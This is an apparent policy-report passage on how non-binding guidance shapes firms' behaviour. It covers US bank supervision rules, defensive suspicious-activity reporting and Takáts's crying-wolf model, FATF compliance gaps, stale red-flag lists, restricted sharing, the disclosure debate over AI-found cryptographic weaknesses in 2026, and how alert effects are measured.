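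The Supreme Court has refused to require more procedure than the Administrative Procedure Act does. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Department of Labor had advised in 2006 that mortgage-loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, then reversed itself in 2010 without inviting comments. The federal appeals court in Washington had held that an agency must consult before changing a settled interpretation of its own regulation. All nine justices rejected this, because the Act requires no more procedure for changing an interpretation than for issuing it. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but objected that judicial deference allowed such interpretations to bind the public in practice. The decision preserves the speed that makes soft law useful, but it also lets agencies change their interpretations without warning firms.

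### Limits on the examiners

US banking agencies have tried to reduce the pressure to follow guidance where banks feel it most, in examinations. In 2018 five of them stated that guidance lacks the force of law. Two bank trade groups then petitioned for a formal rule so that banks would not have to rely on a statement, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Issues Final Rules Clarifying Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021). All five agencies adopted one in 2021. It bars examiners from criticising a bank solely for departing from guidance, including through "matters requiring attention", the formal demands that examiners put to a bank's board, according to Orrick's *Fed formalizes stance on supervisory guidance* (2021). But examiners may still cite guidance as an example of sound practice, and may also criticise the bank's practice itself.

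More recently, in OCC (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and the FDIC kept the 2021 rule unchanged and added new limits. These were proposed in October 2025 and took effect on 2 November 2026. Examiners may now issue a matter requiring attention only for an imprudent practice or an actual violation of a banking law. The practice must be one that has caused material financial harm, or could reasonably be expected to cause it or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. For violations, the agencies intend to issue these matters only when the violation is substantive, such as a repeated one.

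Examiners can raise anything less serious only as a "supervisory observation". They may not require the bank to act on it, track whether the bank has acted, or escalate it merely because the bank keeps declining to act. The OCC expects the reduction in formal demands to save banks more than $100 million a year, which gives some idea of how much work those demands caused.

Opponents argued that rules could not keep up with changes in banking before the 2008 financial crisis, and that weak procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that their own experience did not support the second point.

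The new rule will affect alerts unevenly. It treats anti-money-laundering law as banking law, so a bank whose checks fall short of its legal duty still risks a formal demand. Examiners have less power to back a warning about cyberattacks, because they must connect the weakness to material financial harm, although the agencies gave outdated software and poor patching as examples that could qualify. The information behind an observation can also still affect a bank's rating, so banks still have a reason to heed observations. The Federal Reserve stayed out of the rulemaking but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). It can withdraw guidance more easily than a rule.

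### A checklist

Few texts meet all of the following conditions, and an AI safety institute that can neither inspect nor license developers would start without several of them. A non-binding text is likely to change what firms do if:

- a binding duty already covers the subject, in terms general enough for the text to fill in;
- an authority that can demand corrections sees the firm often, and asks about the text when it does;
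- the firm needs something from that authority, such as a licence, an approval or a good rating;
- someone inside the firm, or a contractor, has the job of turning official texts into procedures;
- the authority is likely to detect a breach of the underlying duty, and the investigation or penalty would hurt;
- the text is public, dated and specific enough to prove later that the firm had been told;
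- competitors are following it too, so that compliance does not put the firm at a disadvantage;
- following it costs less than a dispute with the authority would.

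## Box-ticking and excess reporting

A bank under all of these pressures will probably follow an official list of red flags, but it may do so badly. It can copy the list into its monitoring software and look for nothing else, or it can report every customer who matches. Either way, the bank has a tidy record to show the examiner, but the police learn very little.

### A red flag turned into a software rule

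A large bank's staff can't read every transaction, so the bank has to build an alert's warning signs into its monitoring software. The deepfake alert mentions new accounts with rapid transactions, but the software needs a numerical threshold, so someone at the bank or its software vendor has to decide what counts as rapid. Suppose they choose five outgoing payments in the first 24 hours. The software then flags an account with five payments but not one with four, and an analyst has a few minutes to clear each flagged account or pass it on. The analyst can follow FinCEN's advice to consider the surrounding facts only if there is time. An AI developer working from a list of warning signs could set a similarly arbitrary threshold.

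Criminals can also learn the reporting rules and work around them. US firms must file a currency transaction report on cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and launderers responded by splitting large sums into smaller deposits, known as "smurfing". In 1996 the US added the suspicious activity report (SAR), which depends on the bank's judgement. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) explains that regulators left "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that launderers could not plan around it and banks would have to keep learning how launderers work. A published list of red flags removes some of that vagueness for both banks and launderers.

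Police make little use of cash reports, which require no judgement. In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 167 million of them over ten fiscal years. Law enforcement agencies had looked at about 5.4 per cent through FinCEN's portal. That figure excludes the copies some agencies keep on their own systems. When GAO included those copies for 2023 alone, it found that agencies had looked at less than 3 per cent of the ten years' reports during that year. The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972. If the Treasury had raised it with inflation, to about $72,880 by 2023, banks would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer cash reports every year since 2014.

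### The filing threshold

When a bank decides whether to file a SAR, the pressure comes almost entirely from one side. Regulators fine banks for staying silent about a crime, but not for reporting an honest customer. In simplified form, a bank that wants to keep its costs down files when

chance of wrongdoing × penalty for silence > cost of filing

so its threshold, the lowest chance of wrongdoing worth reporting, is the cost of filing divided by the penalty. Suppose a report takes $100 of staff time. If the penalty is $100,000, or 1,000 times the cost, the bank files whenever the chance of wrongdoing is above 0.1 per cent. If the penalty rises to $1 million, or 10,000 times the cost, the threshold falls to 0.01 per cent. The bank knows no more about its customers than before, but it now reports people who are ten times less likely to be criminals. That is also the base rate at the invented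 bank with the forged identities, so with the higher penalty it would be on the verge of reporting customers picked at random.

Regulators use the term "defensive filing" for when a firm reports weak suspicions to avoid blame, without expecting the report to be useful. In a 2005 passage that Takáts quotes, FinCEN worried that banks had become convinced that the way to stay out of trouble was to file more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

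### Takáts's model of "crying wolf"

The threshold explains why banks file more reports. Takáts (2011), the published version of the paper, adds that this can leave the government with less information.

The model has one bank, one government and one money transfer, which may be laundering. The bank can pay to check the transfer, and the check gives a high or low signal that is right more often than not. The bank then decides whether to file a report, at a further cost, but it cannot say how suspicious it is. The government sees whether the bank reported and decides how hard to investigate. If it proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

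A bank therefore reports even a low-signal transfer when

chance of laundering given a low signal × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of filing

This adds one factor to the simple rule, the chance that the government finds out, because the bank pays only if it does. The government has to set a fine high enough that the bank checks its transfers, but low enough that the bank does not report those it has cleared.

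Suppose, for illustration, that 1 transfer in 100 is laundering, the check is right nine times in ten, and a check costs as much as a report. Suppose also that when banks report only high signals, the government finds it worth uncovering 1 per cent of the laundering in unreported transfers. Takáts's formulas then imply that it should investigate reported transfers hard enough to uncover 74 per cent of the laundering in them.

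| Fine for unreported laundering | What the bank does | Share of reports that concern laundering | Share of all laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Checks nothing and reports nothing | No reports | 9% |
| About 12,000 to 89,000 times the cost of a report | Checks every transfer and reports those with a high signal | 8.3% | 67% |
| More than about 89,000 times the cost | Checks every transfer and reports them all | 1% | 9% |

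As the fine rises, prosecutions increase and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue falls when rates are too high. A bank that reports everything identifies suspects no better than one that reports nothing. It also pays for the checks and reports, so society is worse off than with no fines. Takáts concludes that a government unsure of the right fine should err on the low side.

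He also finds, counterintuitively, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. A government that takes the crime more seriously investigates more, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught, and the same fine puts more pressure on it. By this reasoning, the US was wrong to raise penalties after the attacks of September 2001.

The US figures Takáts collected fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file suspicious activity reports grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Filings by banks and similar institutions rose by an average of about 20,000 reports a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the police had other new priorities after 2001, and Takáts calls it scattered.

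The model also depends on the bank being unable to say how suspicious it finds a transaction. A real SAR includes a narrative, and analysts can use FinCEN's key terms to find the reports they want, so additional reports probably dilute the information less than they do in the model.

The best evidence against a simple crying-wolf effect comes from Italy. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses confidential data to compare inspected banks' reports before and after the inspection with those of other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports, notably when the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. So outside pressure need not degrade reporting. The difference from Takáts's account may arise partly because inspectors can look at how a bank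 reaches its judgements, whereas a fine for a missed crime penalises only a failure to report.

### What the police do with the reports

US firms filed fewer than 700,000 SARs in 2004. By fiscal year 2022 the total was 4.3 million, and it rose in each of the next three years, according to FinCEN. The ten largest filers sent about 45 per cent of the reports for fiscal year 2024 (FinCEN, 2025), which works out at nearly 600 a day each. Penalties have also grown. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2025 across three cases, including one against TD Bank.

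Nobody could read all suspicious activity reports (SARs) closely. The FinCEN Files investigation of 2020 drew on a large leak of SARs, and BuzzFeed News reported that sources said most are never read. The investigation also found that a bank may report a transaction but still process it and earn its fee. Such a bank can file a report instead of doing anything about the customer.

FinCEN's own figures are much more favourable. Of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), opened in fiscal year 2025, 88.6 per cent had at least one filing about the main suspect, but only 11.7 per cent began with a filing, usually a SAR. Cato Institute (2026), from a think tank critical of financial surveillance, estimates that the IRS opened about 2,600 investigations that year, so roughly 300 began with a filing. The IRS is one of 464 agencies that can search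 the reports, so the total for all agencies must be higher.

The two percentages suggest that investigators use the reports more to look up people they already suspect than to find new suspects. Excess reporting does less damage to the first use, because a search for a name still finds that name however many others there are. Investigators had reviewed 16,172 reports in the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's 2025 awards. Excess reporting does much more damage to the search for criminals whom nobody yet suspects, which is the main purpose of red-flag lists.

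The 88.6 per cent figure is also less impressive than it looks because it counts cash reports. Firms file more than 21 million of these a year, many of them presumably about shops and restaurants with honest takings. To tell whether a filing distinguishes suspects, we would also need to know what share of comparable honest business owners have one. In FinCEN's survey of its users, about 90 per cent of some 1,400 respondents said that the data had helped them identify new leads, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit what the results can show.

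### Customers who lose their accounts

The filing rule doesn't account for its effect on customers. Each review of a customer who keeps triggering red flags takes staff time and may expose the bank to a fine if the review turns out to be wrong. If the account earns little, the cheapest course is to close it, which banks call "de-risking".

In a 2018 survey, GAO estimated that about 80 per cent of banks along the US border with Mexico had closed accounts for reasons linked to money laundering risk. Some of those customers were no doubt laundering money, but the border economy relies heavily on cash and cross-border trade, so many honest businesses there resemble the cases described in money laundering typologies.

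Charities that work in war zones are in a similar position, because they send money to places where armed groups operate, often through small local partners. Another 2018 GAO review covered 18 US-funded humanitarian projects. The organisations running 15 of them reported banking problems, such as delayed or refused transfers, in their worldwide work over the previous five years. US law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a SAR, so a charity that loses its account may never learn which flag it raised and cannot correct a mistake.

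Closing accounts can also defeat the purpose of monitoring. A charity that can no longer send a transfer may carry cash instead, and then no bank sees the payment.

### The same pattern among countries

Governments can also meet a standard only on paper. In its mutual evaluations, FATF rates whether each country has the laws and powers that each of the 40 Recommendations calls for, on a technical compliance scale from non-compliant to compliant. It separately rates effectiveness, which is whether the country's system achieves 11 goals, on a scale from low to high.

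FATF (2022) reviewed all these results and found a wide gap between countries' compliance with the standards and their effectiveness. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022), 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the Recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but many still struggled to prosecute large cross-border cases. The gap was especially wide on identifying who really owns companies. Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* reports that 52 per cent of countries had the necessary laws, while 9 per cent met the effectiveness test.

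Newer figures show little change. The Basel Institute on Governance, a Swiss non-profit, rates countries' money laundering risk from 0 to 10. In its *Basel AML Index* (2025), the global average improved only from 5.30 to 5.28. An article on the index reports that technical compliance had risen by an average of 12 percentage points since 2013, mostly because weaker countries caught up. Investment Officer adds that the institute saw no corresponding improvement in effectiveness. The index also covers corruption and political risk, which change slowly, so a modest improvement in the control of money laundering would probably not show up in the score.

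US technical compliance on company ownership rose and then fell, without any change in effectiveness. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) rated the country's effectiveness in this area as low. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their real owners, and FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the US rating on the relevant Recommendation from non-compliant to largely compliant. FinCEN received about 15 million reports from US companies before it exempted them all from reporting in March 2025. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and plans to delete the data on US persons.

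FATF published its next evaluation, FATF (2026), on 1 December. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), a critical commentary that quotes the report at length, notes that the Recommendation is again rated partially compliant. The effectiveness rating is low, as it was ten years earlier.

On the rest of the evaluation, however, the US did better on results than on rules, the reverse of the usual gap. It reached a high or substantial level on nine of the 11 goals, compared with eight in 2016, although FATF has revised some of the goals since then. Between 2024 and 2026, the number of Recommendations on which its technical compliance was satisfactory fell from 32 to 30. Its police and prosecutors are evidently better than its laws, so a country can get good results despite poor marks on its rules.

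### Attempts to bring judgement back

FATF's answer to box-ticking is the risk-based approach, which it put at the centre of its standards in 2012. A firm works out where its own risks are highest and puts more effort there and less elsewhere, using a red-flag list as one input among several. Doing less is the difficult part, because a bank that relaxes its checks on low-risk customers has to defend that choice if one of them turns out to be a launderer, and the penalties in the filing rule discourage it from trying.

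In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies addressed part of this problem in a set of FAQs. They told banks that a transaction close to $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR, and that banks need not document a decision not to file. Many had kept such records in case an examiner asked. Without them, not filing takes less work, which by the filing rule should raise the threshold for filing.

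The larger change is still a proposal. On 7 April 2026 FinCEN proposed to judge firms' anti-money-laundering programmes by measurable effectiveness instead of process, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). The proposal replaced one from 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented it as a way to keep criminals out without burying banks in red tape, DLA Piper (2026) reports. Examiners would judge a programme's design separately from how well the bank runs it, and firms could explicitly give lower risks less priority. In July the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules that would focus its enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). This focus resembles the "safe harbour" that Takáts suggested, which would temporarily exempt banks that generally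 report well from fines. A bank has less reason to report everything if one missed report seldom leads to a penalty.

Practitioners are cautious about FinCEN's proposed rule. The consultancy K2 Integrity calls it a small but meaningful step that will succeed only if examiners apply it consistently. The rule would also give FinCEN a say in other regulators' enforcement against banks. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*, this could restrain penalties or lead FinCEN to add its own more often. The rule was not final as of September 2026, according to American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026).

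Another option is to ask for fewer reports. GAO reported in 2020 that doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut banks' cash reports by 65 per cent in 2018, but their SARs by only 21 per cent. Raising the thresholds would therefore reduce defensive filing much less than routine paperwork. Takáts proposed charging banks a fee for each report to discourage them from filing on weak suspicions. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole. The US has not tried this.

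In November 2026, FinCEN also proposed to make permanent an exemption that spares banks from identifying a company's owners each time the company opens another account (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements*, 2026). Few investigators are likely to miss the repeated checks. Exempting US companies from reporting their owners is harder to defend as a cut in useless paperwork. FATF's assessors found that the US had not shown that the narrower reporting matched its risks, and asked it to restore reporting on US persons.

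There is little evidence so far that any of this improves reporting. According to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026), FinCEN credits its deregulation with $10 billion in savings, but that figure measures what firms no longer spend, not whether the remaining reports are better. SAR filings rose again in fiscal year 2025, but that year ended on 30 September, before the October answers could have had any effect.

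Firms have long asked to be told which of their reports were useful, a request GAO recorded in 2019. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) explains that FinCEN could not meet it because law enforcement agencies usually do not track whether the reports helped them. Congress had ordered the Department of Justice to supply statistics, but the office that drafted them had not consulted the department's own statistical official. FinCEN does hold meetings where banks and police discuss particular crimes. Firms can also share information with each other, and about 65,000 SARs, a little over 1 per cent of the total, mentioned such sharing in fiscal year 2025. Without records of which reports helped law enforcement, examiners will also struggle to judge banks by their effectiveness, as the 2026 proposal would have them do.

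## Who can read a warning, and when it goes out of date

Banks would waste less time on honest customers if red flags were more precise, but a precise public list also shows criminals what to avoid. A forger who reads in FinCEN's deepfake alert that banks look for webcam plugins will try to fool the video check some other way.

At the hypothetical bank with 1,000 forged accounts, the photo check flagged 800 forgeries and 99,990 honest customers. If half of those 800 forgers learn to avoid the flag, it catches only 400. It still flags as many honest customers, so staff still have about 100,000 files to open. They now open about 251 files for each forgery they find, up from 126.

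Some signs are harder to avoid than others. A forger can easily replace a face from an online gallery with a newly generated one. But a launderer can avoid the flag for rapid payments only by leaving the money in the account longer, where the bank or the police may freeze it. Publishing that flag therefore does some good even if every launderer reads it. An authority worried about evasion could publish the signs that are hard to avoid and hold back the rest. FinCEN's nine deepfake flags include both kinds.

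### Do criminals study the lists?

FATF expects criminals to train AI on published typologies, but its horizon scan includes no case of this, so for now it is only a fear, though a reasonable one. A launderer may not need to train a model, because anyone can paste a public alert into a chatbot and ask about it.

Launderers did split their deposits to stay under the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, but a number is much easier to avoid than a described pattern of behavior. In the year after FinCEN published its red flags for pig butchering, firms still filed thousands of reports citing that alert. Many scammers had apparently not read it or could not avoid the red flags, since the scam makes money only if the victim makes large transfers. Neither observation settles whether criminals adapt to published red flags, because those who successfully avoid them rarely appear in the reports.

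### Showing the list to fewer people

An authority can publish a summary and send a fuller version only to the firms that need it. The public text might describe the crime, while the restricted one adds the details a criminal could most easily change, such as which software a forger uses.

The US has thousands of banks, and each extra copy of a restricted list makes a leak more likely. A list sent to every bank would also reach those where launderers have inside help. In 2024, US prosecutors announced that five TD Bank employees had conspired with criminal networks to open and maintain accounts, through which the networks moved $39 million to Colombia.

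Closed exchanges share information with a smaller group. The UK's National Crime Agency set up the Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce with large banks in 2015. Police bring live investigations to vetted bank staff, who search their own records and tell the police what they find. A 2013 law lets firms pass information to the agency without breaching their duty of confidence to customers. FinCEN Exchange, which began in 2017, is looser. FinCEN invites selected firms and police to discuss a particular threat, and firms attend voluntarily.

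Bank staff at these meetings can ask questions and say that a proposed red flag would catch many honest customers. But most members are large firms, and a criminal they turn away can try a small bank or payment company that has not been warned, or that gets a less detailed alert months later.

Restricted texts are also harder to challenge. A charity can't complain that a red flag describes its ordinary work if it has never seen the red flag. Restricting a warning weakens its legal pressure too, because a private warning proves only that its recipients were told about the risk.

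The Traffic Light Protocol, which cybersecurity teams use, governs what recipients may do with a document once they have it. The author gives it one of four main labels:

- Red means that only the individual recipients may see it.
- Amber lets them share it within their organisation and with clients who need to know. A stricter version excludes the clients.
- Green lets them share it with their professional community but not the public.
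- Clear sets no limit.

Labels take little effort to apply and save recipients from asking permission each time they want to share a document. The protocol is itself soft law, and a recipient who ignores a label mainly risks losing access to the next document. An agency doesn't have to justify the label it chooses, so it can restrict an embarrassing document as easily as a dangerous one.

### Old red flags

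Secrecy can delay evasion, but criminals' methods also change for other reasons. FATF cautioned that techniques for detecting deepfakes can quickly become obsolete. Europol, the EU's police agency, told FATF that skilled criminals can now copy a victim's browser behaviour and login credentials, and that malware helps them get past two-factor authentication. A criminal with these tools may not trigger FinCEN's flags for mismatched device data or for refusing multifactor authentication.

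Rules based on old warning signs tend to stay in banks' software, for much the same reason that banks report too much. If a bank deletes a rule and a criminal then gets through, it has to explain why it dropped an official warning sign, whereas nobody fines a bank for keeping a useless rule. Old rules therefore accumulate, and each adds its own false alarms.

FinCEN gives banks little help in deciding what to delete. Its table of key terms has no column for expiry dates. In July 2026 the table still had 16 entries from 2014 or earlier that were not marked as withdrawn, including one from 2009 on the bank rescue that followed the 2008 crisis. It also still had three advisories from 2020 on countries with weak controls, although FATF revises its list of such countries three times a year. An investigator reporting the exploitation of an elderly customer could choose between a key term from 2011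 and one from 2022. FinCEN could keep the old terms in a separate list for analysts, who need them to search old reports.

FinCEN updates some of its warnings. It replaced a 2020 advisory on ransomware in November 2021 and noted this in the table. It also followed a May 2025 alert on cartels' oil smuggling with a supplement in June 2026. Withdrawals are rarer, and only four entries in the table are marked "Rescinded". One covers advisories on Syria. Another is a 2014 advisory on abuse of the programme through which St Kitts and Nevis sells citizenship, which FinCEN withdrew in February 2026. The table has no column for reasons, so a bank reading it can't tell whether FinCEN withdrew that advisory because the programme improved or because diplomatic relations changed.

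The other two are the 2024 alerts on settler violence in the West Bank, which FinCEN withdrew on 29 January 2025. FinCEN issued the first on the day President Biden ordered sanctions over the violence, and President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. The withdrawal followed this change of policy, so banks cannot infer from it whether the red flags worked. Their duty to report suspected crimes stayed the same.

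The effect on trust is harder to establish. A bank that built the 2024 red flags into its software had official backing for less than a year, and might reasonably wait the next time an alert concerns a politically disputed subject. But the damage is probably limited to such subjects. Seven of the nine entries dated 2024, including the one on deepfakes, remained in place after the change of administration. If FinCEN gave its reasons for each withdrawal, banks could tell an outdated warning from one that a new government disliked.

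### The cryptography findings of 2026

AI developers faced a harder version of the publication problem in 2026. Websites, banks and messaging services protect data with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve, and AI models began to find shortcuts. In July, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers used the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

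The companies handled later findings differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the affected algorithms and would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The weaknesses do not affect the "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, and the companies urged everyone to switch to those standards faster.

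The case for withholding the attack method is that the flaw lies in the mathematics, so a software patch can't remove it and every affected system has to switch to another cryptographic method. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their switch to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Until others switch too, anyone with the attack method and enough computing power might be able to read protected data or forge signatures.

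VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that some in US intelligence also feared China could steal the work. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Staying silent also seemed to carry little risk. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects classified systems, said in a joint statement with two other agencies that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

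Unlike most red flags, this secret should also become less dangerous with time. Once systems have switched, publishing the method will do much less harm, although it could still expose data that adversaries recorded before then. The companies have set no date for publication.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, also supports "responsible disclosure" of discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when defenders need time to respond (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she opposes slowing the research itself. Mathematical discoveries will not stay within one country or a few laboratories, she argues, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. Cryptographers also trust a system because many people have openly tried to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption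 products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their statement and disagree with the government. VandeHei reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause this research and that it was unclear whether all of them did. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut the work down. The agency had also suggested that researchers who carry on should hold security clearances and show it their results before anyone else. Goldwasser has the better argument on whether a pause would work, since a pause in the US would not bind laboratories elsewhere. But her point about open scrutiny also counts against the companies' secrecy, because outside cryptographers can't examine a finding they haven't seen.

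Experts could infer more from the warning than it stated. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA published guidance alongside it telling operators of classified systems to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a major cryptography library, concluded from the guidance that the problem probably lay in 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web's traffic. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him as also inferring that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because the NSA had mentioned no progress in building quantum ones. Hostile experts can reason the same way, so a warning that lists what defenders should replace also shows attackers where to look, though it doesn't give them the method.

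The message was confusing for everyone else. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, wrote that his company had received a briefing, that the matter was "a big deal" and that he could not give all the details. Other experts urged calm because they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian cryptography standards, said it was confident in the post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, objects that this assurance seemed to cover only research that Anthropic had already published.

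He fears that organisations will switch in a rush, which costs more than a planned switch and can take important systems offline. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy. He would brief more cryptographers, let them speak publicly, and have NIST rather than the NSA speak for the government. The NSA's codebreaking gives it a reason to keep weaknesses secret, and many cryptographers distrust it.

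Nobody outside this circle can check the official assessment that the threat is not immediate. VandeHei, who approves of the cooperation, still compares the NSA's private scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". Anthropic and OpenAI could reduce this secrecy without releasing their methods. They could let independent cryptographers review the findings and commit to publishing them once critical systems have switched. They could also name the affected algorithms, which would reveal little if Valsorda's inference is correct.

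## Measured effects of alerts on behaviour

The dispute over how much of a warning to publish matters only if warnings change something. An alert could have four effects:

- Firms read it.
- They report more cases, or report them more usefully.
- They change their controls, for example by adding a check when a customer opens an account.
- Harm falls, which for most of FinCEN's alerts means that criminals steal or launder less.

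The first three can happen without the fourth if criminals switch to another method. A very successful alert could also reduce the number of reports, because a bank that starts turning away forged licences will have fewer fraudulent accounts to report later. FinCEN's published evidence is almost entirely about reporting.

### FinCEN's follow-up counts

FinCEN can count the suspicious activity reports that cite an alert's key term. In February 2023 it warned banks about criminals who steal cheques from the post, alter or copy them, and pay them into an account. FinCEN's *Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud* analyses the reports that used the alert's term over the next six months. *Elder Financial Exploitation* covers the year after a June 2022 FinCEN advisory on the theft of older people's money. It also includes reports in which the firm ticked the form's box for that crime without using the advisory's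 key term.

Newer analyses cover longer periods and use reports that FinCEN has linked to a subject. FinCEN's *Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion Linked to Suspected Human Smuggling* came out in August 2026, and an analysis of digital-asset investment scams (also called pig butchering) followed in September. Orrick's *FinCEN reports ransomware payments exceeded $2.1B from 2022 to 2024* (2025) summarises a third, on criminals who lock a victim's computers and demand payment.

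| Subject and date of FinCEN's warning | Period counted | Reports | Average per month | Sum reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elder financial exploitation, June 2022 | June 2022 to June 2023 | 155,415 | about 13,000 | $27 billion |
| Stolen cheques, February 2023 | 27 February to 31 August 2023 | 15,417 | about 2,500 | $688 million |
| Human smuggling, January 2023 | 2023 to 2025 | 67,540 | about 1,900 | $4.9 billion |
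| Digital-asset scams, September 2023 | 8 September 2023 to end of 2025 | 33,904 | about 1,200 | $12.7 billion |
| Ransomware, November 2021 | 2022 to 2024 | 7,395 | about 200 | $2.1 billion |

FinCEN's own list, *Financial Trend Analyses*, had no entry on deepfakes in June 2026, nineteen months after its alert on them. Newsroom America (2026) reports newer analyses on health care fraud and Iranian shadow banking. The one on health care fraud appeared less than six months after FinCEN's advisory on that subject, so FinCEN can work faster than it has on deepfakes.

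The counts are useful evidence that firms read alerts. If a bank's report contains "FIN-2023-MAILTHEFT", somebody at the bank or its software vendor must have read the filing instructions. In six months, 841 institutions used the term, including 635 banks and 165 credit unions. More firms may have read the alert, because those that came across no stolen cheques had nothing to tag. The counts don't show whether anyone studied the red flags.

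A few firms can account for a large share of reports. Two banks filed 50,670 of those on elder exploitation, a third of the total. A change in either bank's filing policy would move the national figure even if crime and other banks' filing stayed the same.

The sums are weaker evidence than the counts. FinCEN warns that they may include failed payments, duplicates, typing errors, and money counted both on its way in and on its way out. In the cheque data, the average report concerned $44,774 and the median $14,215, even after FinCEN removed two reports of more than $1 billion each. The sums are also easy to mistake for losses. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that $12.7 billion "was stolen" in digital-asset scams, whereas FinCEN had described financial activity tied to suspected scams. An October 2026 alert on payments directed by foreign agents gave a total of $8 billion.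 According to EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026), FinCEN cautioned that such filings can include lawful activity and do not verify crimes or losses.

### Why a rising count proves little

A report tagged with the key term from the February 2023 alert does not necessarily show that the alert changed what a bank reported. The count starts from zero because no bank could have used the term earlier, but a bank that had always reported stolen cheques could have simply added the term to its usual reports. According to FinCEN, firms filed over 350,000 reports on cheque fraud in general in 2021 and over 680,000 in 2022. The tagged reports were only about 4 per cent of the cheque-fraud reports to expect in six months at the 2022 rate.

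The number of tagged reports also stayed fairly level, at between 2,307 and 2,918 a month. If the alert had taught banks to notice a crime they used to miss, the number would probably have risen as they retrained staff and changed their software. A level count fits relabelling better, though banks may have learned all they were going to learn in the first few weeks.

Authorities also tend to issue alerts about crimes that are already growing. Suppose reports of some fraud rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a month over a year. FinCEN then issues an alert, and six months later firms are filing 2,400 a month. Comparing the months before and after credits the alert with 400 extra reports. But if the earlier growth had simply continued, firms would have been filing 2,500 by then, so on this estimate the alert reduced reporting by 100. The quantity of interest is

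effect of the alert = reports after the alert − reports firms would have filed without it

and nobody can observe the last term. Researchers have to estimate it, from the earlier trend or from similar firms that did not receive the alert. Relying on the trend can also mislead in the alert's favour. If the authority issues its alert at the peak of an unusual spike, the crime may subside by itself.

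The number of reports can closely follow the amount of crime. Reports of suspected human smuggling fell from 29,266 in 2024 to 11,018 in 2025, according to Orrick's *FinCEN analysis finds financial institutions flagged $4.9B in suspected human smuggling activity* (2026). Illegal crossings of the southwest border also fell sharply, while FinCEN's alert did not change. If the fall in reports mainly reflects a fall in smuggling, a rise in reports of another crime may mainly reflect a rise in that crime.

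Reports of digital-asset scams grew by an average of 10.9 per cent a month, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN identifies nearly $13B in suspected crypto investment scams* (2026). The scams may have spread, banks may have become better at recognising them, and some of the growth may come from defensive filing. In February 2025 FinCEN also reminded firms to use its key terms, which could have raised the count even if firms filed no more reports. The growth can't be divided among these causes.

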